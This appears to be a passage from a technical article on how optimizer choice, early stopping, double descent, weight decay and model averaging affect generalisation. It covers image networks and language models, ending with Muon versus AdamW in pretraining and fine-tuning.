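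If we divide each weight's gradient by its curvature, both weights cover the same fraction of their distance to the fit, 1 − e^(−t), by time t. This flow reaches an excess training loss of 0.102 much sooner, at t = 0.905, when the weights are (0.60, 2.98).

Adam behaves more like a third rule, which steps by the sign of the gradient. Small steps of this kind move both weights equally at first and reach the same training loss at (0.83, 0.83). The table also includes a second case, in which the true weights are (0, 5) and the noise is in the high-curvature direction.

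| | Gradient flow | Sign of the gradient | Equalised curvatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights when stopped | (1.00, 0.48) | (0.83, 0.83) | (0.60, 2.98) |
| **Excess training loss** | **0.102** | **0.102** | **0.102** |
| **Excess test loss, truth (1, 0)** | **0.001** | **0.019** | **0.126** |
| **Excess test loss, truth (0, 5)** | **0.602** | **0.428** | **0.198** |
| Lowest excess test loss at any time, truth (1, 0) | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 0.100 |
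| Lowest excess test loss at any time, truth (0, 5) | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.100 |

All three methods reach (1, 5) if run to the end. Their excess test loss is then 0.125 if the truth is (1, 0) and 0.5 if it is (0, 5). Because there is only one solution, the implicit bias described for models with many exact fits cannot affect which solution they reach. The differences in test loss at equal training loss come entirely from the paths the methods take to that solution.

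The methods rank in opposite orders under the two possible truths. When the noise is in the slow direction, gradient flow has fitted almost none of it by the time it stops, while equalising the curvatures has fitted 60% of it. When the noise is in the fast direction, gradient flow fits nearly all of it and almost none of the signal. The difference remains when each method has its own best stopping time. It shrinks greatly in the second case, but only because gradient flow and the sign method do best there by stopping almost immediately, and an untrained model already has an excess test loss of 0.125.

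### When rescaling the gradient helps

Dividing gradients by curvatures is an example of preconditioning, which means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) compares gradient descent with natural gradient descent in linear regression with more weights than training examples. In this setting, natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which equalises the curvatures of the loss over the whole population.

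When training continues to the end, whether gradient descent or natural gradient descent has lower test error depends on the true weights and the label noise. If the true weights have similar sizes in all directions and there is no noise, gradient descent does better. If they are concentrated on the inputs that vary least, natural gradient descent does better, as the equalised flow did for the true weights (0, 5). Label noise of variance σ² adds σ²/(γ − 1) to the final error of natural gradient descent, where γ is the number of weights per training example, and no fixed preconditioner of the kind studied can make this term smaller. A target that the model can't represent exactly has much the same effect as extra noise.

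Amari and colleagues prove that, for all these preconditioners, the error due to label noise grows steadily with training time. Early stopping therefore reduces this error, which can remove natural gradient descent's main advantage. In some of their calculations, gradient descent is better with early stopping even though natural gradient descent is better at the end of training.

Early stopping doesn't always favour gradient descent, though. For noise-free targets that depend mostly on the least variable inputs, the paper proves that natural gradient descent still has the lowest error when every method stops at its best time.

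One variant computes the preconditioning matrix from the training inputs alone. Started from zero, it converges to the same solution as gradient descent but takes a different path, so the two can differ in test error only if they are stopped before they converge. Natural gradient descent proper depends on how inputs vary across the population, which was estimated in the network experiments from up to 100,000 unlabelled images.

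Those experiments used two-layer networks and compared the methods once training error had fallen below 0.2% of its starting value, which is close to comparing them at equal training loss. With 1,024 training images, both methods got worse as label noise increased, but gradient descent got worse faster. A mixture of the two updates sometimes did better than either.

The theory covers fixed preconditioners but not Adam or many other adaptive methods, whose scaling changes during training. So we can't use it to predict whether Adam will do better or worse than SGD on a particular dataset.

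Amari and colleagues also found that the best time to stop differs greatly between optimizers. In kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a very large set of features, a mixture of the two updates achieves the best possible rate of improvement as the number of examples n grows, and the steps it needs are proportional to log n. Gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows as a power of n. If both methods ran for the same number of steps, at least one would stop far from its best point.

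### A parser on which Adam peaked early

Wilson and colleagues observed such a difference in timing in the one LSTM experiment of theirs that was not a language model. They trained another parser, which builds the structure one decision at a time by grouping words or labelling a group. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of its labelled groups that are correct) with recall R (the share of the correct groups that it finds):

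F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Each optimizer ran for 50 epochs on the Penn Treebank. These are the scores on the development set, which is another name for the validation set:

| | Adam | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch at which F1 reached 91.11 | 6 | 18 |
| Best F1 | 91.11 | 91.24 |
| Epoch of best F1 | 6 | 31 |

Comparing Adam and SGD after a fixed number of epochs is not a fair test of how well they generalise, because it stops them at different stages of overfitting. Stopping both at epoch 6 would favour Adam, since SGD took three times as long to reach the same score. At epoch 50, Adam was 44 epochs past its peak and SGD was 19 epochs past its own.

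Wilson and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by choosing each optimizer's settings according to its best development score within the 50 epochs. SGD led by only 0.13 points on that measure, and they used the same development set to choose the settings, pick the best epoch and measure the result. The parser result is much weaker evidence against Adam than their CIFAR-10 experiment, where the gap was about 2 percentage points of test error.

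Adam's training score kept rising long after epoch 6, even as its learning rate shrank. Under the same decay rule as for the other parser, 44 epochs without a new best score would cut that rate to about 1% of its value. SGD's training and development scores peaked closer together. When Wilson and colleagues ran Adam with its default settings and no such decay, it finished with the best training score of all but did notably worse than tuned Adam on the development set.

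Using the same patience for every optimizer can be unfair in the same way. Five epochs is almost as long as Adam takes to reach its peak, but only a sixth as long as SGD takes. A small patience may therefore stop SGD early because of a random fluctuation. It is safer to let all the runs go well past their peaks and then compare the best saved weights from each on a test set.

### When the first rise is misleading

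Stopping rules are based on the assumption that validation performance won't recover once it has got worse for a while. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed in *Deep Double Descent* that it sometimes does. They trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs with Adam, after giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label. In sufficiently wide networks, test error fell, rose until the network had fitted nearly all its training labels, and then fell again. They called this *epoch-wise double descent*. Test error followed the familiar U-shape in medium-sized networks, where stopping early is best, and kept falling in small ones.

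In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the second descent brought the final test error below the first minimum, so early stopping would have kept the worse network. The pattern appeared with both Adam and SGD and with different learning-rate schedules. More label noise made the peak in test error higher.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through *effective model complexity*, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises it. They propose that test error may peak when this number is close to the size of the training set, because the network can then only just fit the wrong labels, and fitting them distorts its other predictions. With more capacity or more training, it can fit them with less distortion. They offered this as a hypothesis and had no principled way to determine how wide the harmful range is.

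Stephenson and Lee measured how much label noise it takes. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD, changed up to 10% of the labels, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At the standard width and above, they found:

- **Below 2.5% wrong labels:** There was no double descent. With no added noise, test error fell throughout training, so there was nothing to gain from stopping early.
- **From 2.5% to about 5%:** Double descent occurred, and test error was lowest at the end. For a network about 1.4 times as wide, this range extended to 7.5%.
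- **At 10%:** Double descent occurred, but the first minimum was lower than the second, so ordinary early stopping gave the best result.

Early stopping therefore failed only at intermediate levels of noise. These thresholds do not hold in general, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that at 10% noise, test error fell lower in the second descent than at the early-stopping point. Both teams used artificial noise, and human labellers' mistakes may be less random.

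### Removing the second descent

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, dispute the explanation based on complexity. They argue that different parts of a model overfit at different times. For each direction of a linear model, the formula above gives a U-shaped test loss curve, because unfitted signal shrinks while fitted noise grows. The total test loss is the sum of these curves, so it can fall, rise and fall again if one direction passes its minimum before another has made much progress. This can also happen in models with fewer weights than training examples, so it doesn't depend on excess capacity.

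A small change to the two-weight example shows the effect. Keep the curvatures at 1 and 0.01 and the least-squares fit at (1, 5), but let the true weights be (0.8, 5). Under gradient flow, the excess test loss then goes through these stages:

| Time | Excess test loss | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.445 | Neither weight is fitted |
| 1.7 | 0.121 | The first weight is close to its true value of 0.8 |
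| 4.5 | 0.132 | The first weight has overshot towards 1 |
| 10.7 | 0.121 | Progress on the second weight has made up for the overshoot |
| End of training | 0.020 | Both weights have reached the least-squares fit |

After t = 1.7, the test loss doesn't reach a new low until t = 10.7, so a stopping rule would have to let training continue that long to find it. If we equalise the curvatures instead, both weights approach their fitted values at the same rate. The excess test loss falls to 0.004 when the weights are 84% of the way to those values, then rises to 0.020 with no second descent. The minimum of 0.004 is a fifth of the lowest excess test loss that gradient flow reaches.

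Heckel and Yilmaz prove more generally that a stopped linear model reaches its lowest possible test loss when the step sizes are chosen so that every direction reaches its own minimum at the same time. In their example with two features, both carry the same amount of signal, but the second varies much less and takes about 45 times as many steps to fit. Multiplying its step size by about 44 makes both minima occur at the same step.

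They then applied the idea to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, they calculated that the last layer was learning much faster than the convolutional layers. Giving it a smaller step size removed the double descent and reduced the lowest test error reached during training. In ResNet-18, reducing the step size in the later half of the layers also removed the second descent. Their theory doesn't cover these networks, so they worked out which layers to slow down partly by experiment.

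Stephenson and Lee reached a similar view using a linear model with noise only in the high-curvature directions, while the slow directions are clean and informative. To test this on ResNet18, they removed the fine detail from the training images by keeping only the 100 components with the most variance. Double descent disappeared, but test error rose because the discarded detail was useful.

Their second intervention had no such drawback. At various points in training, they replaced the last layer's weights with values from a formula that approximates the fully trained weights. This removed double descent at every noise level they tried, and test error was as low as with standard training or lower. They regard this as a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, because test error did not peak even though the network still went from fitting some of the training labels to fitting all of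 them.

These experiments support the explanation based on different learning speeds, at least for these networks. Changing only the relative step sizes moved the best stopping time, so that time depends partly on the optimizer. Adaptive methods change the relative step sizes of individual weights throughout training, but this doesn't reliably bring the minima together. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent with Adam as well as SGD.

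### How far apart learning and overfitting can be

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) reports a very long delay before the second descent in test loss. The team trained three fully connected networks with Adam on CIFAR-10, with 30% of the labels wrong, and tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately. The largest network, with six hidden layers, learned only the correct labels up to about epoch 100. From then until about epoch 7,000 it also learned the wrong ones, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell again until the run ended at epoch 100,000. Early stopping with an ordinary patience setting would have ended training before this second descent began.

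The networks with two and four hidden layers never showed a second descent in test loss, although they trained for a million epochs. By the end, all three networks had fitted both the correct and the wrong labels about equally well. Fitting the noise completely is therefore not enough to bring test loss back down.

To look for the difference inside the networks, Kubo and colleagues compared, for each class, the average activity that correctly and wrongly labelled images produced in each layer. These averages moved apart during training, mostly in the layers near the output, and less in the smallest network than in the other two. In the largest network, correctly classified test images produced activity like that of the correctly labelled training images. This network may have learned to handle the wrong labels separately, so that they interfered less with new images. But the middle-sized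 network separated the two groups about as well and had no second descent, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) offer a theory of why learning and overfitting take such different amounts of time. They study a network with m hidden units and small initial second-layer weights, trained by gradient flow on noisy targets that depend on a single hidden direction in the input. Time t is measured in the theory's own units, not epochs.

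1. **While t is of order 1,** the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, with almost no gap between them.
2. **Between 1 and m,** training error falls slowly, and test error stays roughly constant.
3. **From about t = m,** the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero and test error rises, as the network loses much of what it had learned about the hidden direction.

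The delay comes from the second-layer weights. The network has enough weights to memorise noise, but it can't do so until the average size of those in the second layer reaches the order of √m. When the targets are pure noise, the theory predicts that this size grows roughly as t/√m, so it reaches the order of √m when t is of order m.

A wider network therefore starts to overfit later, despite its larger capacity. This makes the timing of early stopping less critical, because any stopping time in the long middle stage gives about the same test error. The prediction assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, so it doesn't cover widening a network while keeping the same data.

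The delay also depends on the starting weights. If the second-layer weights start at a size of order √m and are large enough, the network can fit the noise while t is still of order 1, and the long safe period disappears. Liao and colleagues' networks also had worse test results when they started from larger weights.

Montanari and Urbani derived most of these results with an approximation from statistical physics. It closely matched simulations of two-layer networks trained with SGD, and they also proved two simpler results that support the separation of time scales. Their theory has no second descent in test error, which is still high when training ends. The networks whose test error fell again in the experiments were much deeper, and the images they were trained on had more structure than the single hidden direction in the theory.

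The theory covers only gradient flow, but it suggests one way the choice of optimizer could change when overfitting begins. If the network can fit the noise only after its second-layer weights have grown, an optimizer that takes relatively larger steps on those weights should overfit sooner. In Heckel and Yilmaz's five-layer network, slowing the last layer's training improved the best result early stopping could reach, which is consistent with this prediction.

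## Whether the question still matters for transformer language models

Developers usually train large language models on each piece of text once, or at most a few times. Training on fresh text nearly removes the ordinary generalisation gap, so two optimizers that reach the same training loss should reach about the same test loss.

To see why, take step t of a run in which every batch is new. The weights θₜ depend only on earlier batches, so the next batch is as new to them as a test set would be. Averaged over all the batches that the source could supply,

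average of L_batch(θₜ) = L_test(θₜ)

The same rule applies to the gradients, so each step is a noisy step down the test loss. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that training and evaluation loss followed roughly the same trend for every optimizer they tested.

A language model has much less capacity to memorise its training data than the image networks had, though it can still do slightly better on text it has already read. The Chinchilla rule, a common guide to training budgets, calls for about 20 tokens per weight. The network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels had about 33 weights per image.

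Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, point out that language pretraining leaves almost no gap between training and test loss for implicit bias to reduce. Implicit bias could matter again if a model reads the same text many times. Among models with equal test loss, it may also favour those that perform better on downstream tasks, which they were not directly trained to do.

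### Reading the same text many times

Reusing training text may become common, because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that pretraining computation grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. They and several other teams have studied the effects of training a model repeatedly on a small corpus.

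In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. For a given model size, validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. On the same corpus, larger models reached their lowest validation loss in fewer epochs. Comparing two model sizes after the same number of epochs would therefore be unfair, as was comparing Adam and SGD that way on Wilson and colleagues' parser.

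Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. From more than 21,000 runs, they estimated that the best number of epochs is proportional to

U^0.39 / N^0.55

where U is the number of different tokens and N the number of weights. Quadrupling the model size cuts the best number of epochs by slightly more than half.

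As on CIFAR-10, validation loss can be a poor guide to when to stop training. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained an ordinary next-token model with about 600 million weights on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Validation loss began to rise at about 10,000 steps (epoch 28), but scores on two downstream tasks did not begin to fall until about 30,000 steps (epoch 84). Early stopping on validation loss would have ended the run long before those scores peaked.

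### Much stronger weight decay

Many developers use a weight decay of 0.1, the value in the GPT-3 recipe. Kim and colleagues found that this is far too weak when text is scarce. They trained models on 200 million tokens and searched jointly for the best learning rate, number of epochs and weight decay:

| Weights | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
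| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every weight by 0.32% per step, compared with 0.01% for the usual setting.

With the usual weight decay, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, even though Kim and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for both. Choosing the best length of training was therefore not enough to control overfitting. With tuned weight decay, every increase in size helped, and the validation losses closely followed

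L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

with N in billions. By this formula, the largest model is already within about 0.04 nats of the best loss that any single model could reach with this method and corpus.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 100 million tokens. Retuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs lowered the validation loss of a 257-million-weight model from 3.88 to 3.42 (a drop in perplexity from about 48 to 31).

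In the same experiment, stronger weight decay also removed most of a diffusion model's apparent advantage over a next-token model. With a weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the next-token model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is only an upper limit on that model's true loss, so this small difference doesn't show which model is better. But most of the earlier gap came from regularising the next-token model too weakly, much as poor tuning of AdamW had made newer optimizers look faster than they were.

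Random masking still helped a little when added to strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, in which the model predicts the next token with some of the input tokens randomly masked. This lowered validation loss by 0.006 for a model with 72 million weights and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text.

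Larger gains from altered inputs may partly reflect weak weight decay. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-weight model on 75 million tokens. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Combining three alterations lowered it to 3.805. But the weight decay was only 0.033. Kim and colleagues' best value for a model of that size was 0.8, so stronger decay might have achieved much of the same improvement.

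Weight decay also improved downstream results. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased average accuracy on six tasks from 46.8% to 50.0%. A dropout rate of 10% in the feed-forward layers gave 51.3%. Ni and colleagues report that weight decay made little difference to diffusion models in a single epoch but helped in long runs on repeated text. We would expect this if weight decay helps here mainly by limiting overfitting.

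### Averaging separately trained models

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further by training several models from different random starts and averaging their scores for each token. Three models with 300 million weights each together reached a loss below 3.43, the limit predicted for a single model of unlimited size. They predicted that the loss would approach 3.34 as they added more models, or 3.27 when they chose the settings for the group instead of for a single model. The settings chosen for the group used more epochs and less weight decay, which made each model overfit more but improved their averaged scores.

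Yang and colleagues found the same advantage at equal compute. Four averaged models had a validation loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width, which has roughly four times as many weights as each of the four. Averaging also reduced the late rise in validation loss and moved its minimum to a later epoch.

A short calculation with squared error explains the delay. Let A be the average squared error of one model, and let C be the average product of two different models' errors on the same input. The squared error of the average of E models contains E terms of the first kind and E(E − 1) of the second, all divided by E². This gives

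error = C + (A − C)/E

The second part is the variance between models. Averaging reduces it but cannot remove C, which contains the errors the models share.

Yang and colleagues calculated how both parts change over time in a simplified model with as many weights as training examples and no label noise. In one case, late in training, C falls towards a constant with an excess of about D/τ, where τ is training time, while the variance grows as H√τ. The best stopping time minimises

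D/τ + H√τ/E

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ^(3/2) = 2DE/H, so the best stopping time is proportional to E^(2/3), where E is the number of models averaged. With eight models, the best stopping time for each is four times that for a single model. In other cases, the best time is proportional to E or stays within a fixed limit. Stopping each model at its own best validation loss can therefore be too early if the models will be averaged.

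Errors caused by an implicit bias that every run shares are part of C. An experiment could therefore average many models trained with each optimizer and check whether the optimizers still differ in validation loss.

Kim, Xu, Gao and Chen's teams all used AdamW, so their results don't show whether Muon or SGD would overfit sooner on reused text. Here too, a fair comparison would need weight decay tuned separately for each optimizer. Retuning changed Xu and colleagues' validation loss by 0.46 nats, more than ten times the gap of about 0.03 between AdamW and Muon in two of the experiments on larger corpora described below.

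### Equal pretraining loss and unequal downstream results

Liu, Xie and colleagues studied the other way the optimizer could matter, by comparing models whose pretraining loss was close to the lowest possible. To be able to calculate that minimum, they generated text from three sources with known probabilities: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (in which an unseen state changes at random and influences each word), and an existing language model limited to 2,000 tokens. They then trained models to predict masked tokens until the loss came close to the minimum.

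Downstream accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. In another experiment, adding a training objective designed to damage downstream performance without changing the pretraining loss produced models that did worse on downstream tasks.

Such differences are possible because the pretraining loss depends only on the predicted probabilities, and two models can predict the same probabilities from very different internal representations of the text. Downstream tasks usually use the representation. Researchers attach a new output layer to it and train either that layer alone or, in *fine-tuning*, the whole model. A lookup table that holds the correct probabilities for every context is an extreme case. It has the lowest possible pretraining loss, but Liu, Xie and colleagues found that a simple classifier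 did better with a trained model's representation than with the table's probabilities.

They also proved that SGD's batch noise pushes training towards flatter minima, even among models with the lowest possible loss. The noise doesn't vanish at these minima, because even a perfect model can't predict the next token with certainty. In their experiments, among models with equal pretraining loss, those at flatter minima had better downstream results.

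This is good evidence that pretraining loss can miss something useful, but weaker evidence about the choice between ordinary optimizers. The text was artificial, and the team trained its standard models with AdamW. With real text, reaching the lowest possible loss takes too much compute.

### Nexus and the distance between sources

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a training method to improve downstream results without lowering the pretraining loss. They started from the fact that a pretraining corpus mixes sources such as web pages, code and mathematics. The weights that minimise the average loss may be far from the weights that suit any one source.

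Suppose the loss on source k, near its best weights θₖ, is

Lₖ(θ) = c + ½a‖θ − θₖ‖²

Training on K sources with equal shares ends at the mean of the θₖ. Let σ² be the variance of the best weights across all possible sources, and let the downstream task be another random draw from the same distribution. The expected losses are then

pretraining loss = c + ½a(1 − 1/K)σ²

downstream loss = c + ½a(1 + 1/K)σ²

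The downstream loss is higher than the pretraining loss by aσ²/K. With ten sources (K = 10) and a = 1, a region of weight space with c = 1.10 and σ² = 2 has a pretraining loss of 2.0 and a downstream loss of 2.2. Another region, with c = 1.55 and σ² = 1, has the same pretraining loss but a downstream loss of 2.1. The second region is better for new tasks because the sources' best weights are closer together there, even though each source's own minimum is higher.

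This is the ordinary generalisation gap, with sources in place of training examples. New text from the same sources doesn't remove the gap, but it shrinks as the number of sources grows. The theorem assumes that new tasks resemble the old sources, which may not be true of a mathematics exam. A second theorem replaces the simple curves with more general ones but gives only an upper limit on the gap.

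Finding the best weights for every source would be far too expensive. The *Nexus* method therefore tries to make the gradients from different batches point in similar directions:

1. Make a copy of the current weights.
2. For each small batch, compute the gradient at the copy and move the copy a short step of fixed length.
3. After several batches, measure how far the copy has moved in total and pass this to AdamW in place of the gradient.
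4. Let AdamW update the real weights, then start again with a new copy.

The order of the steps matters. With plain gradient steps of size γ on batches 1 and 2, the second gradient comes from a point that the first step has already shifted. Averaged over both possible orders, the total movement is approximately a step down the function

L₁ + L₂ − ½γ g₁·g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. Lowering this function raises g₁·g₂, which is large when the gradients point the same way. Geiping and colleagues' penalty, which let full-batch training match SGD on CIFAR-10, also favoured similar gradients. Fixing the length of the steps in *Nexus* stops training from raising the product just by making the gradients longer.

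The largest models had 3 billion weights in total. The table compares AdamW alone with AdamW plus *Nexus*. The constant schedule lowers the learning rate only near the end of training, and the cosine schedule lowers it throughout. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Training | Method | Pretraining loss | Average downstream loss | Average accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
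| Constant schedule | AdamW | 1.606 | 1.633 | 37.1% | 44% |
| | With *Nexus* | 1.602 | 1.601 | 40.3% | 59% |
| Constant schedule, twice as much text | AdamW | 1.591 | 1.623 | 38.0% | 54% |
| | With *Nexus* | 1.588 | 1.593 | 41.7% | 62% |
| Cosine schedule | AdamW | 1.526 | 1.572 | 41.0% | 60% |
| | With *Nexus* | 1.528 | 1.541 | 43.4% | 59% |

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is the most striking result, but it fell to 8 points with more text and vanished with the cosine schedule. The improvement in average downstream loss was much steadier, at about 0.03 nats in all three comparisons, even though the pretraining losses differed by at most 0.004.

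The effect of changing the step size on the copy is further evidence that the method itself caused the gain. In *Nexus*, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% as the step size increased from 0.01 to 0.10. At 0.40, the pretraining loss worsened to 1.622 and accuracy fell to 37.7%. AdamW showed no such benefit when it was given gradients of fixed length without the sequence of steps on a copy.

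The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker than the evidence that changing the optimizer can improve downstream results at equal pretraining loss. *Nexus* usually made the pretraining gradient more similar to the gradients on downstream tasks, but on GSM8K, where accuracy rose most, the similarity fell from 0.037 to 0.033. The model did still end up closer to weights that suited GSM8K.

### Does Muon learn better features?

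*Nexus* is a deliberate attempt to create a useful implicit bias. Muon was designed for speed, and developers have used it to train models as large as Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. If Muon also changes what a model learns, comparing pretraining loss could overstate or understate its value.

Three papers from 2026 held different things equal and reached different conclusions: *Nexus*; *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, by Ruan, Zhang and colleagues; and *To Use or not to Use Muon*, by Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath.

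| Work | Muon's main rival | Held equal | Finding about Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nexus* | AdamW | Pretraining loss | No downstream benefit beyond its lower loss |
| Ruan and colleagues | Adam | Model, data and length of training | More robust and transferable features |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | SGD | Model and data, in small artificial tasks | Poorer results on unseen combinations |

The *Nexus* comparison is the most direct test of an implicit bias. At 3 billion weights, Muon's final pretraining loss was 0.029 lower than AdamW's, and its average accuracy was 2.3 points higher. But when the team plotted average downstream loss against pretraining loss for checkpoints throughout training, the two optimizers' curves almost coincided. At the same pretraining loss, AdamW seems to have the same downstream loss as Muon. An average over tasks could still hide differences that cancel out,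 and this test didn't include fine-tuning.

Ruan and colleagues compared the robustness and transfer of networks trained with Muon and other optimizers. They pretrained image networks on ImageNet and language models with 124 and 354 million weights on web text. To test robustness, they blurred or otherwise corrupted the images and added typing errors to the text. Muon had the best average result for every model. To test transfer, they trained new classifiers on the image networks' features and fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions. Muon matched or beat the other optimizers on every image task, and its language models had lower perplexity than Adam's on all three sets.

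These models had the same training budget but not necessarily the same pretraining loss. If Muon reached a lower loss, that could explain some or all of its advantage. The team tuned the learning rate and schedule for each optimizer, so the comparison is fair for choosing an optimizer on a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that Muon's features are better at equal loss.

Ruan and colleagues do match the training loss in a theorem about a one-layer classifier. At any given loss, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam, even without a correction for scale. This is possible because cross-entropy depends on the right answer's lead over every wrong answer, not just the best one:

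loss = ln(1 + Σ e^(−lead))

Suppose there are two wrong answers, and the correct answer's score leads each of them by 4.6. The loss is about the same as with leads of 3.9 and 9.2, but the margin, which is the smallest lead, is 4.6 instead of 3.9. Muon spreads its scores more evenly. The theorem covers a special arrangement of classes in groups, with one input per class, so it suggests a cause for the experimental results but doesn't show that the same thing happened in the large models.

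The team's measurements of the models' internal activity support the same conclusion. They calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many independent directions the activity uses. Averaged over layers, it was 16.0 when the smaller language model was trained with Muon and 11.1 when it was trained with Adam. A more varied representation may contain more useful information for a new task, but it may also contain separate solutions to problems that share a rule.

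Dragutinović and colleagues studied that second possibility. In a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time. The time to learn a pattern of strength s is proportional to 1/s, so a pattern of strength 4 takes a quarter as long as one of strength 1. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes each after a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weaker pattern first, in half the time the stronger one takes. Gradient descent therefore starts with a simple solution and gradually adds complexity, a *simplicity bias* that the simplified Muon lacks.

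One experiment tested whether the difference matters, using a task with seven input formats and seven output formats. Each input format represented the same four numbers in its own way, and the network had to turn each number into a fixed pattern. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of formats. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted these pairs perfectly, but only the network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the other 35. That network had learned one shared rule, while the one trained with the simplified Muon had memorised the training pairs.

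They found a similar difference in a small transformer trained with the full version of Muon. The model had to continue sequences that moved around a circle of eight numbers. During training, it saw forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 but backward steps of only 1 and 3. When trained with SGD, it handled backward steps of 2 almost as well as forward steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly on the backward steps of 2.

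Whether the simplicity bias helps depends on the data, as in the earlier linear examples. In another experiment, each handwritten digit had an added pixel whose position also revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape than Muon did, and it did better once the pixel was removed. When the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger pattern, SGD learned it first and Muon did better.

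These tasks show that a network trained with Muon can fit its training data but miss a shared rule that a network trained with SGD learns. The comparison is less informative for language-model developers, who usually choose between Muon and AdamW because SGD trains large transformers poorly. Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs at that scale.

### Changing optimizers for fine-tuning

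Most published models were trained with Adam or AdamW, so fine-tuning one with Muon means switching optimizers after pretraining. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, measured how much this hurts performance. They pretrained two models with 561 million weights on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam, and tuned them to score similarly on a set of benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table gives validation perplexity as a share of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to each matrix.

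| Fine-tuning method | Model pretrained with Muon | Model pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | **0.716** | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | **0.710** |
| LoRA, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Switching to the other optimizer raised the loss by about 0.03 nats for the model pretrained with Muon and 0.01 for the one pretrained with Adam. LoRA narrowed both gaps.

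The effect was larger on mathematics. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a published model with 7 billion weights that its developers had pretrained with AdamW. When they trained all the weights, the model solved 61.7% of GSM8K problems after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. When they used LoRA, it solved about 59.6% with either optimizer. On commonsense questions, changing optimizers made almost no difference.

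Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, measured how much a model learns and forgets during fine-tuning. For each method, they tried many learning rates and looked for the best combinations of loss on the new task and on the original text. Small models pretrained with either optimizer reached better combinations on mathematics, instruction following and code when they were fine-tuned with that same optimizer.

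A standard approximation helps to explain this. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero. If fine-tuning then changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of curvatures. An update of a given size does little damage in flat directions and a lot in steep ones. Liu, Wang and Zhang argue that each optimizer leaves the model with its own pattern of flat and steep directions, and that its later updates fit that pattern better than another optimizer's would.

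Qu and colleagues also found that a model was more sensitive to high learning rates after a change of optimizer. That supports the idea that mismatched updates disturb what the model has already learned, and it may explain why LoRA helps, since LoRA limits the change to the weights. Even if that explanation is wrong, the two optimizers must have reached solutions that differ in ways benchmark scores and pretraining loss don't show.

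### A lower pretraining loss but a worse fine-tuned model

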